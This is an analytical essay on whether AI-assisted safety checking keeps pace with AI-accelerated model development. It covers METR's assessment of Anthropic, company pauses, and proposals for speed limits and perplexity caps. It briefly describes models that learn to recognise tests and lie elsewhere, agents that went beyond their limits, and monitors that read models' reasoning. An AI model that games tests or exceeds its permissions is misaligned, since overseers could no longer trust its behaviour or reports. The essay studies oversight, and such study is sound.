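ICLR would be a good place to begin, because it publishes its reviews and many of its rejected papers. A research team could draw 300 accepted papers from 2018, 300 from 2022 and 300 from 2026, and identify the main claim of each before starting. With samples of this size, the team would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 20 to 30 per cent between two of those years. Independent groups would then record separately whether:

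- the code runs and gives the published result
- the result holds with new random seeds and fresh test data
- the new method still wins when the older ones get equally careful tuning
- the experiment supports the explanation in the paper

The team should examine rejected papers in the same way. If they contained as many errors as accepted ones, reviewers would be selecting for something other than correctness. Comparing the years would show whether errors became more common as submissions grew, though the team would have to allow for changes in the kind of research people do.

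The replicators will miss some mistakes too. The team could measure how many by planting known errors in copies of some papers and giving the same copies to the replicators, human reviewers and language models. This would also provide the measurement missing from the ICML experiment. Papers about the largest models would be the hardest to include, because outsiders can seldom repeat the training.

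## Whether AI-assisted research speeds up checking as much as building

Reproducing hundreds of papers by hand would be slow, but AI agents could now rerun much of the code. AI developers use the same kind of agents to build their next models. If AI speeds up checking and building equally, researchers can examine each new model about as thoroughly as the last, provided that models don't become harder to examine. If checking depends more on human time than building does, it will fall behind even as it gets faster.

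### How a faster check can still fall behind

Suppose a team takes ten weeks to check a model. It spends half of that time running tests, which AI makes four times as fast. It spends the other half interviewing staff, reading results and deciding what they mean, which AI doesn't speed up. The check now takes 6.25 weeks (5 + 5/4), so it is 1.6 times as fast. But if the developer now builds a model in five weeks instead of ten, the team can't keep up. Each model waits 1.25 weeks longer than the one before it, and the ninth waits ten weeks before anyone starts to check it.

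Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which originally described how much extra processors could speed up a program. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. For checking, this gives:

| Share of checking that AI speeds up | Whole check, if AI makes that share 4 times as fast | Whole check, if AI makes that share instant |
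|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 10 times |

For checking to keep up with a doubling in the speed of building, AI would have to make the work that takes up two-thirds of checking time four times as fast. If AI could speed up only the work that takes up half of that time, that work would have to become instant.

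Hiring a second team would clear the queue, but each check would still take 6.25 weeks, and the developer would finish another model in that time. The developer would have to either hold each model back until its check ended or start using it unchecked.

Building also has slow parts, such as training runs and deciding what to try next, so it isn't clear that AI has made building close to twice as fast.

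### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis.

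METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. They also interviewed about 15 staff members, but didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length.

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

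Part of the evidence is that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

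When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which could make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Epoch AI's steady trend is compatible with METR's finding because Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, while METR also counted Anthropic models that the public can't use. METR dated these by the day most Anthropic employees gained access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the newest unreleased models explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Those models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

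### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out one explanation, that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster. It guessed, though very uncertainly, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate.

Causes other than AI probably contributed more to the speed-up in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. METR's guess is still some evidence, because its evaluators had seen the internal data and, according to thezvi, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

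Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

The polls and METR's estimate could both be right. By Amdahl's law, doing 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster makes the whole job about twice as fast. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run.

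So far, AI has mainly assisted human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but staff described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

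Its estimate of the acceleration could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if AI is about to automate more of the research.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't judge most of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still tell readers when a conclusion depended on the removed evidence.

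Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. In his full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he adds that this would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

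McCandlish's argument is reasonable, because if Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method could help its rivals do the same. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would make the same argument, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Whichever motive was stronger, competition limited what the public could learn, even after Anthropic had given METR access that the evaluators called unprecedented. A developer with no close rivals would have had much less reason to remove anything.

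Readers therefore have to trust METR, which has been open about its conflicts of interest. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without revealing anything to rivals. Congress could also subpoena the evidence, an option thezvi supports. McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis could fill some of the gaps, but it would again come from the company itself.

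### Sixteen weeks behind

Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report without an outside review of the part on automated research. METR reviewed that part over eleven weeks and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

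The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been accurate, but it hid how close to 2 the company thought the figure was.

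METR's review came out 16 weeks after 15 July. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two newer models, one in August or September and another in September or October. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously would have in 32. METR was also working on a larger assessment during that time, so the review alone might have taken less time. Even so, the evaluators had free AI tools and the developer's help, and they finished after Anthropic had trained newer models than the ones they were checking.

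The value of such a review also depends on people noticing what an argument leaves out. In its May 2026 review of the February report, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, a gap that no benchmark score would have revealed. Six months later, METR reported that this acceleration was probably happening.

### Which answers are cheap to verify

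AI helps checkers most when a person can confirm its answer without repeating the work. If an agent searches for a week and finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice, someone can confirm this in a minute by entering the prompt. Some parts of scrutiny are like this, but each has a harder question next to it:

| What an AI agent finds | How a person confirms it | What is harder to establish |
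|---|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats a safeguard | Enter the prompt | Whether other prompts would work |
| A mistake in a proof | Read the faulty step | Whether the rest is correct |
| Different numbers when it reruns an experiment | Run the same code | Which explanation is right |
| Test questions in the training data | Look at the passages | Whether reworded copies remain |
| A change that reduces bad behaviour in tests | Repeat the tests | Whether the model only recognises the tests |

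If a thousand agents searched a model for faults and found none, a person would still have to decide whether they had searched in the right places. AI is therefore likely to increase the number of known faults much faster than it increases confidence that no serious ones remain. Developers need that confidence to decide whether a model is safe enough.

Some AI companies hope to automate work on *alignment*, which means making an AI system do what its developers intend. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on both deep learning and alignment. Automating alignment work is plausible for failures that developers can already measure. If a model lies in 20 per cent of test conversations, an agent could try hundreds of changes to its training and keep the one that reduces lying the most. If a safety researcher used to skip experiments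 because they took a day to set up, AI helps them as much as it helps anyone else.

An AI agent trying to make a model more honest may choose a change that only teaches the model to recognise the test conversations, so that it still lies elsewhere. An agent that builds models can make a similar mistake by optimising for a benchmark score, but customers will soon notice. Lying that happens only outside tests may go unnoticed until it does harm. So even when AI speeds up both kinds of experiment equally, a safety result needs more checking before anyone should rely on it.

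### Work that still needs people

In programming, work that passes its tests can still fall far short of acceptable. In mid-2025, METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. AI models have improved so much since then that the failure rate is out of date, but developers still need a way to tell whether code that passes its tests is good enough.

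Human review can become a bottleneck as output grows. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and that they now direct and review the work instead of typing it. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality.

If an engineer used to spend 10 per cent of the week reviewing code, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 80 per cent of the week. An engineer who used to spend 20 per cent would need more than a week. A company in this position can have AI do some of the reviewing, let people read less closely, or write less code.

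AI reviewers can probably catch many ordinary bugs. But if the reviewer and the writer are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots. The company then needs people to test the reviewer, which takes time, though less than reading every line.

Checkers also have to replace tests that have become too easy for newer models. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the August estimate partly because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate. AI can help write harder tasks, but METR's time horizon also depends on knowing how long each task takes a skilled person. Timing five people on a task that takes a month of full-time work requires about 800 hours of human labour. AI can't reduce those hours, because human time is what is being measured, and testing better models requires longer tasks.

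METR could still run evaluations by estimating the time instead or relying on other measures. But each substitute weakens the link to what people can do, which was the reason for using human time.

### Whether developers use AI to check

Checking may be limited by a developer's choices as well as by human time, because a developer with AI that could do more checking may use it mostly for building. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 90 people who build and 10 who check, and AI adds the equivalent of another 100. If the company divides the extra labour in the old proportion, it ends up with 180 builders and 20 checkers. If it gives 95 per cent of the extra labour to building, it ends up with 185 builders and 15 checkers, so building more than doubles while checking grows by only half.

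Competition encourages the second choice, because customers can see a more capable model much more easily than a better-checked one. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Anthropic's checkers are getting their share of the speed-up.

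The two limits call for different remedies. If developers are giving too little AI labour to checking, they could agree on a minimum share or governments could require one. If checking is slow because people need time to think and to observe models in use, more computing power won't help much, and developers would have to wait longer before using or releasing a model.

### Timing the checkers

Researchers could measure the speed-up in checking with a trial in which some evaluators use AI and others don't. METR's studies of programmers show that such trials have become difficult to run. In the first study, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. That result is too old to be a reliable guide to current tools, but it is a good reason to distrust polls in which people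 estimate their own gains.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the trial will understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task.

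A trial of checking could avoid some of these problems by giving every team AI but varying how much each may use. Researchers would record the calendar time each check took, so it wouldn't matter how many agents a team ran at once. They could also plant known faults in the models to see whether faster teams missed more of them.

They would repeat the trial each year with new models and tools, and compare the results with the time developers take to achieve a given gain in capability. If checking and development times both halved and the teams still found the same share of faults, AI would be helping checkers as much as builders. If checking sped up more slowly, a breakdown of the teams' time would show why. Human time would be the bottleneck if tests took up a shrinking share of each check while interviews and judgement took as long as before.

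The trial would show what checkers can do with AI, but not how much of it developers let them use. Embedded evaluators could find out by completing the check Anthropic dropped and repeating it at other companies. They would need to count the computing power that agents use for safety research as well as the amount that goes into training, since a company could increase one while cutting the other.

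## Whether a developer can slow down without losing its place

If checkers can't work faster, developers can give them more time by slowing down. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals, and the race models give different predictions of how they would respond. Anthropic and OpenAI both held work back in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what a developer loses by doing so.

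### What the companies delayed

A developer can delay a model's training, its release or its use inside the company. If it delays only the release, it gives up sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. A delay in training slows the growth of capability itself. These were the main cases:

| What the company held back | When and for how long | Stated reason | What it released around then or next |
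|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | About four months, February to June | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Claude Fable 5, 9 June |
| OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Security after the July break-in | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | From late September, until it trusted its new safeguards | Agents that went beyond their limits | Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November |
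| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Poor results in internal safety tests | Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |

According to Tech Trenches, a critical technology blog, Amodei later wrote that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. When Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, came out in June, it was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the capability index. If Mythos was already about that good in February, Anthropic gave up a clear lead by holding it back.

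OpenAI's two-week pause in August, reported by Axios, affected more than training. Greg Brockman said the company stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers six days later.

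In an essay described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but it didn't give a figure. OpenAI had also dropped the planned successor to Astra, but thezvi reports that Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 were out by late November, less than two months after the dropped release had been due.

Anthropic's November delay is different because it concerns *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by processing vast amounts of it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and also postponed the full internal use of another frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines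 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

Smaller research projects continued, however, and Amodei expects them to make up some but not all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It launched two models on 9 November, before that pause, so customers had new products to buy throughout the delay.

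Other developers also kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Rivals had probably trained these models before they knew about Anthropic's delay, so the launches don't show that they ignored it.

### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given how close the leading American developers are to one another. At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on the capability index. That is enough to lose first place when the top two models are 0.3 points apart, as they were in June. It is also about a fifth of the average American lead over China.

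The delay will affect sales later, from the date the model would otherwise have gone on sale. Anthropic's reported $65 billion in annual revenue comes to about $7.5 billion every six weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent. A six-week delay would cost about $750 million in revenue, less than 1 per cent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it first sold shares to the public in November. The loss would be much larger if customers left during those weeks and didn't come back.

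Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omitted ones, so the warning is weak evidence of how large Anthropic expects these effects to be.

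thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Freedom Bunker reports that the prospectus also describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. Investors therefore had little reason to expect a long slowdown.

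Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI. The week before, they had dipped below the initial price of $83. But MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month. The rise therefore can't show what investors thought the delay would cost, although they clearly didn't panic.

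In 2026, a leading developer could delay some of its work for weeks, or a release for months, and remain among the leaders. None of these delays lasted a year. Freedom Bunker reported that, according to people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, so a company that holds back a release may still keep its technical lead.

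### Can outsiders confirm a delay?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when the security work is good enough to continue. A commenter quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects that the company missed its schedule and called the delay restraint.

The prospectus is some evidence against this, because a false statement to investors could lead to lawsuits. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date. But a company can postpone a training run for several reasons at once, including late chips or an unfinished design, and outsiders can't tell how much safety contributed. The transfer of more than 100 engineers would be harder to explain as a missed deadline, and an evaluator inside the company could confirm it.

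Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear close to a product launch or a share sale. This is a weak argument. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any announcement would fall near a launch, and Tech Trenches admits it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

### How Amodei's speed limit would work

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic said it would give evaluators desks, entry badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. It has since begun working with them. thezvi thinks that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has not given them the same access as employees, partly because it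 has trade secrets to protect.

The November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier:

- **Before training or internal use,** a company would have to assess the risks. It would also have to report serious incidents.
- **Before release,** a government agency or a licensed third party would test the model, and could block it.
- **At all times,** embedded evaluators would check the company's practices from inside, as some bank supervisors do.
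- **After training,** the company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.
- **At set levels of capability,** the company would have to stop training or deploying a model until its safety and security had improved enough.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for its own models. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows a process that could otherwise become self-reinforcing.

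An invented example shows how much a wait might achieve. Suppose the next model takes eight months to build, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. During the wait, researchers keep working with the older models. Each new model would then be ready after this many months:

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 8 |
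| Second | 12 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Third | 14 | 14.5 | 17 |
| Fourth | 15 | 15.8 | 19 |

By the fourth model, the 14-day wait has given people about three extra weeks, and the 90-day wait has given them four extra months. Development still accelerates with the 90-day wait, and the fourth model arrives two months after the third, before the company may use the third for research. A fixed wait therefore slows development usefully while each model takes many months to build, but regulators would have to lengthen it as development sped up.

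The wait could also be hard to enforce because safety research and capability research overlap. A company might use a new model to improve its monitoring software and then use that software to run larger experiments. Amodei says an evaluator could decide which work is exempt, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of what the model did during that time.

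Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies may spend on improving capabilities, but prefers capability thresholds. Thresholds are probably better, because a company that finds more efficient methods can build a stronger model with the same computing power. But the thresholds don't exist yet, and Amodei would have an agency set them. The agency would need tests that can detect a dangerous model before it is finished.

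In his essay, Amodei asks for much stronger rules than those in a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft leaked in October, and under it only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model. The department would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic soon promised to revise that part, and Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law. In the essay, he names no sponsor in Congress for the speed limit.

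### OpenAI's limits and the meaning of perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he suggested measuring such limits partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

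A language model reads text one *token* at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the *N* tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower scores mean better predictions.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of those probabilities is 0.01. The log-perplexity is then 4.61/4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among about three equally likely tokens.

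The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of the scores that OpenAI published, which come from tests on its own internal code. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
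| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| An OpenAI model that solved open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

A small change in the score can come with a large change in what a model can do, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which. That uncertainty is a reason to pause and examine the model before entering the range. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range is a forecast, not the limit he proposes.

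Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor models better. They now rely heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Developing a successor to these monitors could be the milestone that lets everyone continue. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects AI to speed up such work too, but probably not enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

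Altman and Brockman developed the idea in an essay on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so there should be a limit on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's. Society could raise the limit as safety methods and people's abilities improved. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how much frontier capability may grow each year.

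### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Two models can make equally good predictions and get different scores because they divide text differently. Suppose both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of one-eighth. The first treats it as a single token, so its log-perplexity is ln 8, or 2.08. The second splits it into three tokens, so its log-perplexity is a third of that, or 0.69.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested measuring bits per byte instead. A probability of one-eighth equals 3 bits, and "unbelievable" takes up 12 bytes, so both models would score 0.25. This solves the token problem, but companies would still have to test their models on the same text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that test data usually mixes several kinds of language, and they built a benchmark that measures models on 546 kinds. A model can do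 well on computer code and badly on another kind of text, so a company could improve its average score just by testing on more code.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, and the two companies already divided text in the same way. But OpenAI had to give Microsoft access to the data. If every developer had the test, some of it might end up in their training data, and their models would seem to predict better than they do. An independent evaluator could avoid this by keeping the test text secret and running every model on it.

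Google DeepMind researchers point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. Its perplexity is 2.2, and its first choice is never right. Another gives the right token 0.9 in eight cases out of ten and 0.01 in the other two. Its first choice is right eight times out of ten, even though its perplexity is higher, at 2.7. Real models rarely differ this neatly, but a regulator couldn't rely on perplexity alone.

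Perplexity also doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI improved its models mainly by teaching them to reason. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have built most of the later models without breaking the agreement.

This weakness is serious if perplexity is the only limit, but less so if it is one measure among several, as Pachocki proposes. Perplexity gives a warning during pretraining, before a company has finished the model. It is also better than a limit on computing power at detecting more efficient methods.

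The plan has no first limit or date. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that it doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the later essay doesn't specify the consequences for a company that broke the agreement either. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he wants a law to enforce the limits.

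### What the White House Accord leaves out

Some shared rules already exist. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei writes that it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman said the companies had agreed to develop safety standards and best practices.

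The Accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast or how far a company may improve its models. An auditor could discover that a company had broken its own safety rules, but the Accord gives nobody the power to stop the company's next training run. The Accord is therefore more likely to improve what companies know about each other's safety than to slow them down. That knowledge could still help with a later agreement, because a company that slows down needs a way to find out what the others are doing.

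### Does competition law stand in the way?

Rivals that agree to slow down together may break the law. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. They could see an agreement to delay new AI models as such a deal. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to consider exemptions that would let American companies coordinate on safety, according to Știrile ProTV.

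A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they privately agree to delay training. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that argued that racing is dangerous would face a similar objection.

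But much of what Amodei and OpenAI propose doesn't need a private agreement:

- Each company can delay its own models, as Anthropic did, if it decides to do so independently.
- Companies can lobby together for a law that limits all of them, and can then comply with it.
- They can usually develop technical safety standards together, as long as they don't use them to exclude competitors or restrict supply.

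Competition law is therefore an obstacle to a secret or informal pact, and probably to a voluntary ceiling on capability like the one OpenAI wants. But it doesn't adequately explain why a company can't slow down alone or support legislation. A narrow exemption, with a government agency present at the talks and a public record of any agreement, would reduce the risk that the companies also discussed prices or customers.

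### Objections to slowing down

Trump's main objection is that the United States must win the race with China. Amodei's law would bind only American companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was just 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one ranking, the Respan Index, according to Freedom Bunker. In the invented example above, the 90-day wait delayed the fourth model by four months, more than half of a seven-month lead. Amodei answers that the United States can take reasonable precautions without losing the race and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills for that purpose, including one on chip security.

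His answer is convincing for a short delay, but less so for one that regulators can keep extending. Chinese developers would also slow down somewhat, since they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

David Sacks says that if Amodei really thinks AI could end humanity, he shouldn't be running Anthropic. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the other developers to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Both have a point, because a company that thinks its own next model is too dangerous can stop without a law. But their argument doesn't address the danger from other companies' models, which would remain.

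Open-model developers also worry that common standards and embedded evaluators would suit large closed companies best, a concern close to the charge of regulatory capture. Nvidia argued in its July letter on open weights that relying on a few closed models was itself a danger. Nvidia also profits from rapid development, since companies that train more models need more chips. Even so, it signed the White House Accord, which calls for audits but not for a slower pace.

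Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Courts, published decisions and time limits could help control those officials. But a regulator that had to win a long court case before it could delay a model would probably act too late.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has declared that Anthropic is not a safe company, and more than 100 people protested in San Francisco, according to Tech Trenches.

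### What would show that restraint spreads

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators and Microsoft's decision to publish its perplexity show that developers can copy each other's openness within days. Openness puts a developer at less of a disadvantage than delay does, but it still presents difficulties. OpenAI acknowledged that competitors can tell from its scores where it stands. Anthropic may have to wait until 14 December to publish its own scores, because US securities rules restrict what a company can say soon after it first sells shares.

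OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that one developer's restraint leads others to slow down, because they followed failures by OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI would probably have paused even if no rival had. It would be better evidence if a company without such failures postponed a training run soon after a competitor did.

To recognise this, outsiders would need to know what each company had planned. Developers could tell embedded evaluators in advance when they intended to start each large training run, and the evaluators could later publish whether the date changed and why. If several companies postponed their runs after one announced a delay, and no chip shortage or technical problem explained it, restraint would have spread. If the others kept to their plans or started early, the company that slowed down would know how far its caution had set it back.

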